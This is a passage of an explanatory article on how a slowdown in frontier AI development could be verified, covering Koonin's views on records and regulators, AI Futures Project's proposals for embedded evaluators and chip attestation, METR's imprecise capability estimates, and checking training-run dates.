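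Koonin's argument is therefore much stronger against a global agreement than against a domestic one. He wrote it in June 2026, before Amodei's essays. He does want developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body, as banks do for examiners. But he points out that banks depend on government charters and deposit insurance, whereas an AI company could move abroad or release its models publicly. Moving would be slow, though, for a company that needs very large data centres.

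AI Futures Project thinks evaluators inside American companies could check how the companies use their computing power, and whistleblowers could provide a further safeguard. The evaluators would have to look for ways companies might get around the rule. For example, a company could sell model access to a customer that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The group proposes banning both these purchases and training on customers' data. Software could provide more evidence, because some chips can certify which program they ran. For an agreement with China, the group wants hardware such as network taps, which record traffic between machines, but much of that hardware still needs development.

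Counting computing power doesn't show how fast capability is growing, because researchers find more efficient methods. A company that stayed within its 5% limit could still improve its models faster than regulators intended. Someone would also have to measure capability, but current measurements are too imprecise to confirm a modest slowdown. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic had then slowed by a third, its new pace would still have been within that range.

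Dates are easier to check. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems could confirm that the company didn't start its next big training run before January. That would verify the delay only if Anthropic had been ready to start in November, so the evaluator would also need to see the original schedule and what was holding the project up. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and they may be enough for a promise like this one. But they would need access to the internal plans and conversations that OpenAI's assessors largely can't see and even METR can't always describe in public.
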